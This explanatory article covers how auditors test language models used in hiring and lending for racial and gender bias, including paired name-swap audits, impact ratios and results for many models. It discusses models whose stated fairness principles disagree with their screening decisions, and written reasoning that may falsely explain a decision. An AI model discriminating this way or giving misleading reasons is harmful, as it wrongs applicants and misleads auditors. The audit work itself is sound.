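# Auditing AI models used in hiring and lending when their stated principles and their decisions disagree

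## What does it mean for a model's principles and its decisions to disagree?

Large language models are the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini. They learn from very large amounts of text and produce text in reply to a prompt. Employers and lenders have begun using them to read résumés, summarise loan files and recommend which applicants should advance. An auditor who wants to know whether such a model treats applicants fairly can ask it about fairness, or can give it applications and examine its output. The two methods sometimes lead to opposite conclusions.

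Suppose someone asks a model whether an applicant's race should affect their chance of an interview. The model answers no, probably with a paragraph on equal opportunity. The same model then gets a job posting and a résumé, in a set-up like that of Gao, Jiang and Yan (2026), in *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?*: a standard prompt tells it to act as a hiring manager and to reply with one word, "yes" or "no", on whether to advance the candidate to a phone screen. The name on the résumé is Greg Baker, and the model replies "yes". A second run uses the same posting and the same résumé under the name Jamal Baker, and the model replies "no". (Gao and colleagues draw their names from lists of distinctively White and distinctively Black names that economists compiled for earlier experiments on employers. Greg and Jamal are an illustration here, not one of their findings.)

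The second reply doesn't contradict the principle on its own, since "no" is a proper answer to a résumé. The principle concerns a comparison, so only the two replies together can violate it. Even one pair is weak evidence, because a language model can answer the same prompt differently on different runs. Auditors therefore submit many such pairs, a method known as a paired audit, and check whether the answers consistently lean one way. If they do, it isn't obvious which of the two answers to call the model's real position, or whether it has one.

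### What would be wrong with the decision

A protected characteristic is a trait, such as race, sex, age, religion or disability, that the law forbids employers or lenders to use against someone. The list varies by country and statute.

Disparate treatment means treating a person differently because of a protected characteristic. If Greg and Jamal got different decisions because of the race their names suggest, that is disparate treatment in the plain sense, though courts apply more detailed tests.

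Disparate impact means that a neutral practice disadvantages a protected group without sufficient justification. Suppose a screening model rejects everyone with an employment gap of more than a year. It applies the rule to men and women alike, but more women than men have taken time out to raise children. If the gap has little to do with how well people do the job, the rule has a disparate impact on women. A paired audit that swaps only the name would miss this, because both copies of the résumé contain the same gap. The rule also does not obviously contradict a stated principle that sex must not affect hiring. People who complain that a model's decisions contradict its principles usually mean disparate treatment.

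Some cases fall between the two. *Evaluating the Promise and Pitfalls of LLMs in Hiring Decisions* (2025) describes Amazon's résumé-ranking model, which made news in 2018 because it had learned to mark down résumés containing the word "women's", as in "women's chess club". The word indicated the applicant's sex, so the model didn't need a separate field for it. Names can also signal race and gender. *Bias in the Tails* (2026) builds sets of résumés that differ only in the applicant's full name, and it uses race and gender labels to describe what a name signals, not to state facts about anyone. The hiring model in the example receives the name "Jamal" but not his race.

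### Where language models sit in hiring

Hiring is a chain of smaller decisions. *From Matching Models to Recruiting Agents* (Zhao and Wei, 2026) follows it from working out what the job requires, through gathering, filtering and ranking candidates and judging the evidence on each, to contacting people and seeing how the hire turns out. Mistakes early in the chain limit every later step, because even the best ranking cannot include a qualified applicant whom the search never retrieved. Since 2023, language models have taken on work at many of these steps, such as filling out sparse résumés, extracting requirements from job descriptions, and reordering shortlists with reasons attached. Some now search for candidates too. A LinkedIn executive told Computer Weekly that one such system, Hiring Assistant, searches the site's billion-member database on behalf of hiring teams.

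SHRM, an American association for human resources (HR) staff, surveyed 1,908 HR professionals in December 2025 for *The State of AI in HR 2026*. Of these, 39% said their HR function used AI. Recruiting was the most common use, at 27%. Most uses were routine, such as parsing résumés and scheduling interviews, though some respondents also used AI to match candidates to jobs.

These tools can end up making decisions themselves, even though vendors often describe them as support for a human decision-maker. *Recruitment rewired*, published in March 2026 by the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), the UK's data protection regulator, concludes that many employers are probably letting software decide with no meaningful human involvement. The ICO contacted 37 employers and judged that 16 were likely to be making fully automated decisions, although most of the employers it spoke to thought the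 rules on such decisions were unlikely to apply to them. The inquiry covered automated tools in general, not only language models. The ICO found that employers tended to use the tools early, to score and rank candidates before any direct contact with a person. An applicant who scores low at that stage may therefore never get any other decision.

The form of the output also matters. *Can AI Judge You?* (2026) compares a shortlist-or-reject verdict, a numerical score, a choice between two résumés, and a ranking of several. Suppose a model gives Greg 81 out of 100 and Jamal 79. Both get an interview if the cut-off is 70, but only Greg does if it is 80. A ranking has no cut-off, but it has to put someone first. *Evaluating LLM Behavior in Hiring* (2026) tests both scoring and ranking by having a model score freelancers one at a time for projects on the Malt platform and then rank them in threes.

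Sometimes the model only writes a summary for a recruiter, as in the use *Bias in the Tails* examines, so there are no "yes" or "no" decisions to count. A slightly less enthusiastic sentence about Jamal could still influence the recruiter, who would never learn that Greg's summary was worded differently.

### Where they sit in lending

Banks used statistical credit scoring long before they had language models, and they still rely mostly on the older methods. The European Central Bank (ECB) held workshops with 13 banks between May and August 2025. Ten of them used AI for credit scoring, but none used generative AI, which includes language models, for that purpose. The ECB's *AI workshops with banks 2025* (2025) lists their reasons as development time, cost and trustworthiness. Singh, Schupbach and colleagues (2025) report in *AI's impact on banking* that the main AI method was the decision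 tree, a model that sorts applicants by a series of questions about their data, though they warn against generalising from so small a sample. People still made most of the credit decisions, except on small retail loans.

The Cambridge Centre for Alternative Finance's *2026 Global AI in Financial Services Report* (2026) found that 54% of firms were at least piloting AI in credit risk and underwriting (deciding whether to lend, and on what terms). This figure is easy to misread because it counts AI of every kind.

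Lenders mostly use language models for tasks other than credit scoring. Institutions surveyed by McKinsey and IACPM, an association of credit portfolio managers, (2025) prioritized using them to compile information for underwriters and draft the credit memo. *LLM-Based Policy Compliance Verification of Loan Applications* (2026), which came out of an internship at Erste Bank in Austria, uses a language model to check applications against lending policy. *Could Large Language Models work as Post-hoc Explainability Tools* (2026) considers a setup in which a conventional model scores the borrower, a statistical tool calculates how much each factor contributed, and a language model puts the result into prose. PYMNTS's *The Housing Market Hands More Decisions to AI* (2026) describes AI agents that shorten mortgage applications and handle routine servicing.

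A lender could also have a language model recommend approval or an interest rate directly from the loan file. *Responsible LLM Deployment for High-Stake Decisions by Decentralized Technologies and Human-AI Interactions* (2025) describes a similar use, in which models help human underwriters decide on small-business loans. An audit in which a model approves or prices mortgages on its own therefore tests what lenders could do more than what the ECB's 13 banks reported doing in 2025. Lenders may be moving closer to this use. Reuters' *US bank regulators ramp up scrutiny of AI use at financial companies* (2026) reports that banks are extending AI from virtual assistants into credit underwriting, though it does not distinguish language models from other AI.

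### Four channels of evidence

An auditor who comes across the Greg and Jamal result has four kinds of evidence, or channels, to draw on.

The easiest evidence to collect is the model's stated principles, meaning its answers to questions about how employers and lenders should treat applicants. These answers show which norms the model can state and whether it would give a recruiter good advice on discrimination. Because the questions don't involve a specific applicant, the answers alone can't show how the model treats applicants.

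Task outputs are the scores, rankings, approvals and rejections that the model produces when it evaluates applicants. These are the outputs that affect people's lives. With enough matched pairs, an auditor can use them to tell whether a name shifts decisions, in which direction and by how much, but not why. The results are evidence about only one prompt, kind of job and form of output. A model that passes the test with yes-or-no verdicts on accountants might fail it with rankings of warehouse staff.

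A model's written reasoning is either the explanation it gives with its decision or its chain of thought, the text that many models produce before they answer. Suppose the model writes that Jamal's experience is a weak match for the role. That could be a fair comment on his résumé, but it cannot explain why Greg got through, because Greg's experience is the same, word for word. Researchers use the term "unverbalized bias" when a factor shifts a model's decisions and the written reasoning does not cite it. If the reasoning does cite the applicant's name as a reason against them, the auditor already has strong evidence. In lending, where a language model is used to explain the score of a conventional credit model, the reason and the decision come from two different programs, so a mismatch between them is not a contradiction within one model.

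A model's internal representations are the numerical states inside it while it processes an application. Researchers with access to them can check whether they encode the applicant's probable race, and can alter them to see whether the decision changes. The second test is more important because a model trained on a lot of English text will almost certainly encode that "Jamal" is more common among Black Americans than among White ones, even if its decision doesn't depend on that association. Outside auditors of commercial models usually have no access to these representations.

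### Whose principles?

Here, a model's stated principles are the answers it produces when someone asks for its views, such as what it thinks about race in hiring. "The model's principles" can also refer to two other texts, which are not included here. The developer (the company that trained the model) may publish rules for how it should behave, and the operator (the employer or lender that deploys it) may write into the prompt that it must ignore race and sex.

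The type of failure depends on which of these texts the "no" to Jamal conflicts with. If the developer's rules forbid discrimination, the decision shows that training did not fully produce the behaviour the developer wanted, whatever the model would say about its principles. If the operator told the model in the prompt to ignore race, the model failed to follow an instruction, the same type of fault as exceeding a word limit but with far worse consequences. The operator's prompt can also affect what the model says about its principles. If an auditor asks about them while the instruction is still in the prompt, the model may just paraphrase it, and the auditor would learn nothing about what the model would have answered without it.

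### Is the model a hypocrite?

The model in the example professes equality but discriminates in its decisions. The Greg and Jamal result doesn't establish that this is hypocrisy, because a hypocrite holds one view while professing another, and the model may not hold any view in that sense.

A model's stated principles and its decisions can disagree partly because of how developers train it. A language model first learns to predict the next piece of text across an enormous collection of writing. In post-training, the developer trains it further, for instance on examples of good answers and on ratings of its own answers, so that it follows instructions and keeps to norms. A reply such as "race should not matter" may reflect what post-training rewarded rather than a principle that also governs how the model reads résumés.

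Gu, Wang and Han (2025), in *Alignment Revisited*, offer a more careful vocabulary. They borrow it from economics, which separates stated preferences (what people report wanting) from revealed preferences (what their choices imply). They put a general question to a model in ten paraphrases and record how often it endorses each of two competing principles. Then they give it concrete choices and record how often it picks the option that fits each principle. A deviation occurs when the favourite changes:

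$$\arg\max_{P} \Pr(P) \neq \arg\max_{P} \Pr(P \mid \text{context})$$

Here $\Pr(P)$ is the probability that the model adopts principle $P$ when asked in general terms, and $\Pr(P \mid \text{context})$ is the probability that it does so in the concrete case. They also measure the size of the gap, most simply as the absolute difference between the two probabilities. The size is more useful for hiring. Suppose a model endorses ignoring race in ten paraphrases out of ten but ignores it in only seven concrete cases out of ten. The gap is 0.3, but by the definition above there is no deviation, because the model still favours ignoring race, even though it failed to do so for the applicants in three cases.

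The method depends heavily on whether the two prompts test the same principle, and some of Gu and colleagues' prompts don't. One general question is whether people put looks above money when they choose a partner. The concrete version tells the model that it is Peter and has to pick Veronica or Flora. The general question is about what people typically do, so Peter's choice can't contradict the answer. Another item asks whether language models should avoid gender stereotypes about jobs, then has the model choose "she" or "he" for a nurse and, separately, for an engineer. Because there is no neutral option, neither choice alone breaks the principle. Only the pattern of "she" for nurses and "he" for engineers does, much as a violation in the hiring case shows up only when the two résumés are compared. Résumé audits match the prompts better, since the principle and the task both concern how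 to treat applicants.

Even there, the prompts have little in common. One asks an open question about ethics and names race outright. The other supplies a job, a résumé and a role to play, demands a single word, and never mentions race. Gu and colleagues suggest that a model infers from its context which principle applies, so that a small change of wording can bring a different one to the fore. They also take care to start a fresh chat for every prompt, because a model that has just endorsed a principle tends to stay consistent with it for the rest of the conversation. That is some evidence against a settled belief, which ought to operate whether or not anyone has just asked about it. (It's weak evidence. People also behave better right after a question about their values.)

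In *Implicit Bias in LLMs*, Lin and Li (2025) compare the disagreement to human psychology, where a person can sincerely value equality and still react to a face or an accent out of habit. Their example is a model that rejects the suggestion that men make better leaders but may still favour men for leadership posts. This comparison is more charitable than a charge of hypocrisy because it treats the statement as sincere and the decision as a lapse. But it relies on a distinction between what people consciously endorse and what they do automatically. A language model's behaviour can't show that it has anything like this distinction, and it is far from clear that it does.

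Hypocrisy is also possible. Evidence for it would be internal representations showing that the model registers Jamal Baker's probable race and that the decision depends on it, while the written reasoning gives a false explanation. The two replies alone cannot show which reading is correct. Jamal misses his phone screen on all of them, but they differ in how much an auditor could have predicted from the model's first answer. The answer about race would help predict the screening decision if both replies came from one settled belief, but it may not help at all if each reply is little more than a response to its own prompt.

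## How do auditors measure bias in a model's decisions?

Economists developed this method before language models existed, to study whether employers discriminate. Ordinary employment data can't settle that question, because a firm that interviews Greg and not Jamal may have seen a difference in their applications that a researcher can't see. When researchers write the applications themselves, they know exactly how the applications differ.

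For *Are Emily and Greg More Employable Than Lakisha and Jamal?*, Bertrand and Mullainathan (2004) sent nearly 5,000 invented résumés in response to more than 1,300 newspaper job ads in Boston and Chicago. Most ads received two stronger and two weaker résumés. At each quality level, the researchers randomly assigned a distinctively White name, such as Emily Walsh, to one résumé and a distinctively Black name, such as Lakisha Washington, to the other. Employers called back 9.65% of the applicants with White names and 6.45% of those with Black names.

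In *Systemic Discrimination Among Large U.S. Employers*, Kline, Rose and Walters (2022) ran a far larger version, sending 83,643 applications to 108 big companies. Within 30 days, employers had contacted 25.1% of the applicants with White names and 23.0% of those with Black names. The economists applied for up to 125 jobs at each company, which also let them compare companies. The worst fifth of companies accounted for nearly half of the contacts that Black applicants lost.

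The researchers in both experiments could not send an employer the same résumé twice with only the name changed, because someone would have noticed. They sent different résumés and assigned the names at random, so the two groups matched on average over thousands of applications but not pair by pair. A language model that gets each request in a fresh session has no memory of the previous one, so an auditor can submit the same file twice with only the name changed. This comparison is cleaner than any the economists could make with employers, and it costs far less.

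### From matched files to a decision gap

Gao and colleagues follow Kline, Rose and Walters closely in their audit. They start from 6,006 real entry-level job postings and build four pairs of candidate profiles for each, 24,024 pairs in all. Only the first and last names differ within a pair. They use the same prompt throughout and set the temperature, which controls the randomness in the model's choice of words, to zero so that the model returns its most likely answer. A script then looks for the first "yes" or "no" in each reply and discards replies that contain neither.

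A pair can come out in four ways. Both candidates may advance, or neither, or only the one with the White name, or only the one with the Black name. Pairs in which both get the same answer add equally to each group's total and drop out when the auditor subtracts one rate from the other. That leaves the discordant pairs. If $b$ is the number in which only the White name advances, $c$ the number in which only the Black name does, and $n$ the number of all pairs, the decision gap in percentage points is

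$$\Delta = \left[\Pr(\text{yes} \mid \text{White}) - \Pr(\text{yes} \mid \text{Black})\right] \times 100 = \frac{b - c}{n} \times 100$$

For GPT-3.5-turbo, an OpenAI model from 2023, $b$ was 953 and $c$ was 443:

$$\Delta = \frac{953 - 443}{24{,}024} \times 100 \approx 2.12$$

Could luck produce a gap of that size? If the race a name suggests made no difference, each discordant pair would be a coin toss, and 1,396 tosses should split into roughly 698 and 698. McNemar's test measures how far the actual split is from an even one:

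$$\chi^2 = \frac{(|b - c| - 1)^2}{b + c} = \frac{509^2}{1{,}396} \approx 185.6$$

The 1 in the numerator is a small correction for approximating whole-number counts with a smooth curve. Chance alone would produce a value above 3.84 only about one time in twenty, so it is not a plausible explanation for a value of 185.6.

The test treats the pairs as independent, but they aren't quite, because four pairs share each posting and an unusual posting can count four times. Gao and colleagues therefore also drew 2,000 random samples of postings, with replacement, keeping each posting's four pairs together, and recalculated the gap for each sample. The middle 95% of the results ran from 1.82 to 2.43 points, so the conclusion doesn't change.

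McNemar's test doesn't measure how large a bias is. Discordant counts of 953 and 443 in an audit of a million pairs would give the same statistic, 185.6, but the gap would be only 0.05 percentage points. An auditor needs to report both the statistic and the gap, and preferably $b$ and $c$ themselves, because many decisions can change even when the gap is near zero. OpenAI's GPT-oss-120b had 1,382 discordant pairs in one direction and 1,421 in the other. Its gap is statistically indistinguishable from zero, yet changing the name changed the decision in nearly 12% of pairs. Some of those decisions may have changed because the model reacts to any change in the text, whatever race the name suggests. An auditor could estimate how many by swapping one White name for another and counting the discordant pairs again.

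### The impact ratio and the four-fifths rule

Regulators have tended to use a different measure, which needs no invented applicants. A group's selection rate is the share of its applicants who receive the favourable decision. Its impact ratio is that rate divided by the rate of the most selected group:

$$\text{impact ratio}_g = \frac{\text{selection rate}_g}{\max_h \, \text{selection rate}_h}$$

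Under the four-fifths rule, a rule of thumb from the US Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), it is a sign of adverse impact if the ratio of a group's selection rate to the highest group's rate is below 0.8.

The ratio depends on how selective the process is as well as how far apart the groups are. It gives an odd result when applied to the three experiments above.

| Experiment | White names selected | Black names selected | Gap (points) | Impact ratio | Four-fifths rule |
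|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bertrand and Mullainathan | 9.65% | 6.45% | 3.20 | 0.67 | fails |
| Kline and colleagues | 25.1% | 23.0% | 2.1 | 0.92 | passes |
| GPT-3.5-turbo, from Gao and colleagues | about 92% | about 90% | 2.12 | about 0.98 | passes |

The companies in the second row comfortably pass the four-fifths rule as a group, although the experiment is among the strongest evidence of hiring discrimination collected so far. GPT-3.5-turbo passes by even more because it advanced 91% of all candidates, and a gap between two groups breaks the rule only when it exceeds a fifth of the higher selection rate. The same 2.12-point gap would fail if the model had advanced 10% of White names and 7.88% of Black names, a ratio of 0.79. The GPT-3.5-turbo result also looks worse when auditors compare rejections instead of selections, because the model rejected Black names roughly a quarter more often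 than White names.

Gao and colleagues describe GPT-3.5-turbo's gap as larger than the human one, citing a within-employer gap of 1.6 points from the experiment on 108 companies. But the model's gap is about the same as the headline figure of 2.1 points that Kline and colleagues give. The selection rates also complicate the comparison, because a two-point gap means something different when nine in ten candidates advance than when one in four does.

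The two measures can also disagree in the opposite direction. Suppose a model advances everyone who holds a certain certificate and nobody else. Among the applicants, 600 of 1,000 men and 400 of 1,000 women hold it. The selection rates are 60% and 40%, so the impact ratio for women is 0.67 and the model fails. As with the rule on employment gaps, a paired audit would find no discordant pairs and a gap of zero. Whether the 0.67 is a problem depends on whether the job needs the certificate, which neither measure tests. A paired audit tests for disparate treatment, while an impact ratio is a first screen for disparate impact.

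### Both measures on the same applications

Gaebler, Goel and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing large language models for race & gender disparities*, tried both measures on one task. Through a public records request they obtained real applications for teaching jobs in a large Texas school district, and they kept the 801 applicants who had both a résumé and a recorded video interview. Each model received the job description, the résumé and a transcript of the interview. It wrote a short summary of the candidate and then gave ratings from 1 to 5, ending with an overall hiring recommendation. There were 11 models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Mistral, the newest of them from mid-2024. (As far as the researchers know, the district itself does not use algorithms to evaluate applicants.)

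In their working paper, *Auditing the Use of Language Models to Guide Hiring Decisions*, Gaebler and colleagues first calculated impact ratios on the real applicants. The models produced ratings rather than decisions, so the researchers had to choose a cut-off, and the results depended on their choice. GPT-3.5 gave its top rating of 5 more often to Black and Hispanic applicants than to White ones. With a cut-off of 4 the pattern reversed, and with a cut-off of 3 the groups were nearly equal. New York City's bias-audit law sets the cut-off at the median score, so auditors don't have to choose one. Almost all of the 11 models could fail the four-fifths rule at some cut-off, according to the paper's supplement. One of them, Claude Instant, gave no Black or Hispanic applicant a 5, so its impact ratio at that cut-off was zero.

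The estimates were also very imprecise, because only about 80 applicants, a tenth of the total, were Hispanic. If 20 of them meet the cutoff and White applicants meet it at the same 25% rate, the ratio of the two rates is 1.0. If four of those 20 miss the cutoff because they are rated one point lower, the ratio falls to 0.8. Even a precise ratio couldn't have separated bias in the model from any real differences in the applicants' qualifications.

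For the paired audit, the researchers made eight versions of every application, one for each combination of four races and two genders. They changed the name, title and pronouns, and replaced the applicant's college with one of three comparable Texas universities, since the original might have been a historically Black college or a women's college. They also asked the models to state each invented applicant's race and gender. When the models answered, their answers closely matched what the researchers intended.

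This method was much more precise because it compared each application with copies of itself, which removed the differences between applicants. The models rated women slightly above men, and generally rated Black, Hispanic and Asian applicants slightly above White ones. Mistral's models showed smaller gaps by race. In terms of hiring rates, the differences were a few percentage points, and were largest at the highest cut-offs. Gaebler and colleagues suspect that post-training meant to correct older biases caused these differences, but they did not test that.

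The researchers then reran the audit on GPT-3.5 with several changes. They reworded the prompt four times by having a model translate it into a foreign language and back, left out the summary, left out the interview, moved the job to a mostly White district in West Virginia, and told the model to follow EEOC guidelines. The pattern persisted each time. One weakness of the audit is that it discarded unusable replies. Mixtral 8x7B gave such replies in about a quarter of cases, and 6.3 percentage points more often for Asian applicants than for White ones, so its remaining ratings no longer cover evenly matched groups.

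The study also shows that a paired audit can't detect bias based on less obvious signs of race and gender. When the researchers stripped names, pronouns and other obvious signs from the real applications, the impact ratios barely changed, and a simple statistical model could still predict race and gender from what remained. A vendor that deletes names before the model reads a résumé will pass any audit that swaps only names, because the model never sees them, even if it scores people lower for how they speak or where they have worked.

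### What does a name signal?

Families of different incomes and education choose different names, so an employer who rejects Jamal might be reacting to his presumed social class rather than his race. Bertrand and Mullainathan checked this by comparing each first name's callback rate with the education of mothers who chose that name, and found little relationship. Kline and colleagues compared first names within each combination of race and sex and detected no name that did better or worse than the others. Both results suggest that employers were responding to race.

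Auditors can't safely assume the same of models. *AgentFairBench* (2026), a set of test cases for hiring, lending and medical triage, asked four models what they inferred from each name. All four identified the intended race every time. One labelled 93% of the Black names as lower in social status, while another labelled none that way, and no model gave that label to a White name. Gaebler and colleagues did allow for the effects of individual names and found their gaps largely unchanged, but that doesn't answer the objection. If a model treats nearly all Black names as lower-status, comparing one Black name with another won't reveal it. The audit still shows that the name changed the decision, but not which association with the name was responsible. Varying race while holding perceived status fixed would take a different experiment.

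Audit results can depend on which signal of race is used. *Different Demographic Cues Yield Inconsistent Conclusions About LLM Personalization and Bias* (2026) compares names with dialect, earlier conversation and a direct statement of the user's identity. The direction of bias found using a single signal differed from the majority result across signals in 32.4% of cases for race and 22.6% for gender. Results based on names rarely differed from the majority, while those based on dialect often did. This gives mild support for using names as a stand-in for other signals, but a model that shows no racial bias when tested with names may still show it with other signals.

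### Verdicts, scores and rankings

Most of the audits above assess one candidate at a time. A recruiter with one vacancy compares candidates, and the comparison might reveal a bias that separate assessments don't. Martin Lukk found a similar effect in charitable aid in 2026. The same models favoured minority applicants when they rated appeals one at a time, but penalised some of those applicants when they ranked appeals side by side.

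Vohra and Ravikiran (2026), in *The Audit Decides the Verdict*, looked for the same reversal in hiring, lending and medical triage. They gave five current models identical files under different names and asked for a score from 1 to 5, a yes-or-no decision, or a ranking of four. When the models ranked four copies of one file under four names and were allowed to declare ties, they tied them every time, which gave no information about bias. Forcing a strict order would have been worse, because with identical files only position on the page could systematically affect the order. The researchers therefore had the models rank four applications of different quality, and rotated the names so that each race appeared equally often at every quality level and in every position.

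The reversal did not appear, and no gap in any of the three formats remained statistically significant after the researchers corrected for the number of comparisons. The candidate listed first gained 0.11 of a rank, which is about as large as the largest demographic effect they measured. An auditor who always lists Greg before Jamal could easily report this order effect as racial bias. The result covers only rankings that allow ties, and a hiring tool that must produce a strict order might behave differently.

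Finding no gap means little unless the audit could have detected one. Vohra and Ravikiran tested theirs by planting disparities of known size in the triage rankings. The audit measured a planted disparity of 0.50 as 0.48 and one of 0.10 as 0.08, but the margin of error for the smaller one included zero, so the method can't reliably detect biases that small without more data. The researchers also report that, in a rerun with a reworded prompt, their schedule mistakenly gave better applications to the White names. Applications with White names averaged 3.43 and those with Black names 3.01, which looked like a serious bias triggered by the new wording. The difference nearly vanished when they compared applications of similar quality. The method depends on matching, which can fail without any obvious sign even in a large, careful audit.

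### Prompts and temperature

Evidence is mixed on whether a prompt's wording changes the measured bias. Gaebler and colleagues still found gaps after rewording their prompt four ways, and Vohra and Ravikiran found that two rewordings had no effect. But *Status Association Does Not Reliably Predict Decision Leakage* (2026) describes an earlier hiring audit in which the effects of names varied with the prompt template. The task can matter more than the wording. *Before a Human Reads the Name* (2026), a review of why name-swap studies conflict, cites a study that compared three tasks and found the most bias in advice on salary negotiation and almost none in answers to benchmark questions.

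Temperature zero makes an audit easier to repeat, but it can distort the size of a bias. Suppose a model's probability of answering "yes" is 95% for Greg and 85% for Jamal. At temperature zero, both get a "yes" every time and the audit records no difference. If the model instead samples answers according to their probabilities, it rejects Jamal three times as often as Greg. If the probabilities are 51% and 49%, Greg always advances at temperature zero and Jamal never does, although the difference in probability is tiny. Gaebler and colleagues kept each model's default temperature. An applicant's rating then varied by around half a point between runs, which they could tolerate because they averaged over thousands of files.

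Gao and colleagues also switched off the models' chain of thought where they could, as did Vohra and Ravikiran. When Vohra and Ravikiran switched it back on for two models, a small advantage for Black names in hiring scores almost disappeared. Two models are too few to generalise from, but an employer may well run its model with chain of thought on. It makes sense to audit with the employer's own prompt and settings, then vary them to see whether the result holds.

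### Many comparisons at once

If an auditor accepts a 5% risk of a false alarm on each test and runs 14 independent tests on models with no bias, the chance of at least one false alarm is about 51%. With 36 tests, it is about 84%. The number of tests in an audit grows quickly because every extra model, group, job type and output format adds more.

The crudest way to account for running many tests is the Bonferroni correction, which divides the accepted risk of a false positive by the number of tests. Gao and colleagues tested 14 models for racial gaps, so their significance threshold fell from 0.05 to about 0.0036. The gaps for Gemini-2.5-flash and Grok-4.1-fast were no longer significant, but GPT-3.5-turbo's gap remained significant by a wide margin.

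A less strict approach limits the share of false alarms among the findings rather than the chance of even one. Kline and colleagues used it to identify individual companies that discriminated. Holding that share to 5%, they concluded that 23 of the 108 companies discriminated against Black applicants, and expected at most about one of those 23 findings to be wrong. Either correction makes small biases harder to detect, so an auditor who tests everything may be able to prove very little. Vohra and Ravikiran dealt with this by choosing one main comparison before collecting data and treating every other result as secondary.

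## What have audits of hiring models found?

Audits of hiring models disagree on which applicants the models favour. A much-cited early audit found a strong preference for White names. Later audits of chat models mostly found small advantages for women, but their results on race differ. The disagreement comes partly from changes in the models, but the same model can also favour men in one task and women in another.

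### Embedding models in 2024

*Gender, Race, and Intersectional Bias in Resume Screening via Language Model Retrieval* (Wilson and Caliskan, 2024) tested three embedding models built on Mistral-7B, a small language model. An embedding model converts a text into a list of numbers, and similar texts get similar lists. A recruiting tool can compare these lists to find the résumés closest to a job description.

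The researchers took 554 résumés and 571 job descriptions from nine occupations and put a name at the top of each résumé. The surname was always Williams, which Black and White Americans are about equally likely to have. For each job description, they selected the closest 10% of résumés and checked whether every group had an equal share. They ran 27 tests, one for each combination of three models and nine occupations. White names had a significantly larger share in 85.1% of the tests and Black names in 8.6%. Men's names had a larger share in 51.9% and women's in 11.1%. When the researchers compared only White men's names with Black men's, the White names had the larger share in all 27 tests.

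The 85.1% is a share of tests, and a test counts the same whether the lead is large or barely significant. So it doesn't mean that a White applicant beats an identical Black applicant 85% of the time.

The result also depends on how common the names are. Wilson and Caliskan chose White names that appear about 5.5 times as often in a large text collection as the Black men's names, to mirror the US population. When they switched to equally frequent names, the result reversed: Black names led in 51.9% of tests and White names in 22.2%. Real applicant pools do contain more of the common White names, so the first version is arguably the better forecast of what would happen to real people. But it can't show whether the models react to race or to rarity. (The frequencies are rough, too. The White women's names include May, Hope and Virginia, which a text count can't easily separate from the month,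 the noun and the state.)

An embedding model used this way returns only a similarity score, so there are no stated principles for the score to contradict. Most later audits test chat models, which do produce statements of principle.

### 361,000 invented résumés

An, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Gender and Racial Biases in Large Language Models*, had GPT-3.5 score about 361,000 invented résumés for 20 entry-level jobs. They randomly assigned each applicant a name, and a work history, education and skills drawn from realistic distributions. The racial and gender groups therefore had matching qualifications only on average, as in the experiments on human employers.

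On a scale from 0 to 100, Black women scored 0.38 points higher than comparable White men, White women scored 0.22 points higher, and Black men scored 0.30 points lower. Near a cut-off, even these small differences change who advances. With a cut-off of 80, which about 35% of applicants met, Black women were 1.7 percentage points more likely to pass than comparable White men, White women were 1.4 points more likely, and Black men were 1.4 points less likely.

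An audit that compared applicants only by race would have missed most of these differences. With men and women combined, Black applicants scored only 0.07 points below White applicants, because the advantage for Black women offset most of the penalty for Black men. The gap between Black women and Black men was 0.68 points.

The journal version (*PNAS Nexus*, 2025) covers five models: Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Gemini 1.5 Flash, Llama 3-70b, GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4o. The researchers' summary on VoxDev, *AI hiring tools exhibit complex gender and racial biases* (2025), reports that all five scored women higher. It attributes the penalty for Black men to "most models" in one place and to all five in another.

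### Fourteen chat models from 2023 to 2026

Gao and colleagues tested models released over three years with the same prompt and the same set of job postings, so their audit is the most direct evidence on whether newer models behave differently. Their test for sex used 48,048 pairs per model, twice as many as the test for race. In the table, positive gaps favour White names or men, and negative gaps favour Black names or women. All gaps are in percentage points, and "n.s." marks those not significant after the Bonferroni correction.

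| Model | Release | White minus Black | Men minus women |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5-turbo | May 2023 | +2.12 | +1.92 |
| Claude 3 Haiku | Mar 2024 | −0.35 (n.s.) | −5.80 |
| GPT-4o-mini | Jul 2024 | −0.61 | −1.85 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Jul 2024 | −3.01 | −0.84 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | Nov 2024 | −0.16 (n.s.) | −0.53 |
| Gemini-2.5-flash | Jun 2025 | −0.37 (n.s.) | −0.03 (n.s.) |
| GPT-oss-120b | Aug 2025 | −0.16 (n.s.) | −0.68 |
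| DeepSeek-V3.1 | Aug 2025 | −1.04 | −2.12 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | Oct 2025 | −0.70 | −0.41 |
| Grok-4.1-fast | Nov 2025 | −0.40 (n.s.) | no result |
| Qwen3.5-397B | Feb 2026 | −1.04 | −0.63 |
| GPT-5.4-mini | Mar 2026 | −0.14 (n.s.) | +0.11 (n.s.) |
| Gemma-4-31B | Mar 2026 | −0.67 | −0.18 (n.s.) |
| GLM-5.1 | Apr 2026 | −1.60 | −0.67 |

(Gao and colleagues date Claude Haiku 4.5 to October 2024, but Anthropic released it a year later.)

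GPT-3.5-turbo was the only model that significantly favoured White names and the only one that significantly favoured men. Of the 13 later models, seven favoured Black names and six had no clear racial gap. Nine of the 12 later models with results for sex favoured women.

Gao and colleagues call this a reversal between generations and suspect that post-training caused it, though they did not test that explanation. Their audit included only one older model, so the claim that models used to favour White names needs support from other studies. The evidence that recent models don't favour White names in this task is much stronger because it covers 13 models from eight developers.

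The researchers' figures give little support to their claim that models with a larger racial gap also tend to have a larger gender gap, a pattern that would fit a common cause. The correlation is about 0.31 across the 13 models with both results, and about −0.07 without GPT-3.5-turbo. For example, Llama-3.1-8B has by far the largest gap in favour of Black names but only a modest one in favour of women, while Claude 3 Haiku has the largest gap in favour of women and no clear racial gap.

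Claude 3 Haiku's gap is also the only one in the table large enough to fail the four-fifths rule. The model advanced roughly 22% of men and 28% of women, an impact ratio of about 0.79.

The results for GPT-oss-120b call for some caution. It advanced 13% of candidates in the race audit and 45% in the sex audit, although both audits used the same prompt and postings. Gao and colleagues don't explain the difference, which is far larger than any gap they set out to measure.

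### The newest models

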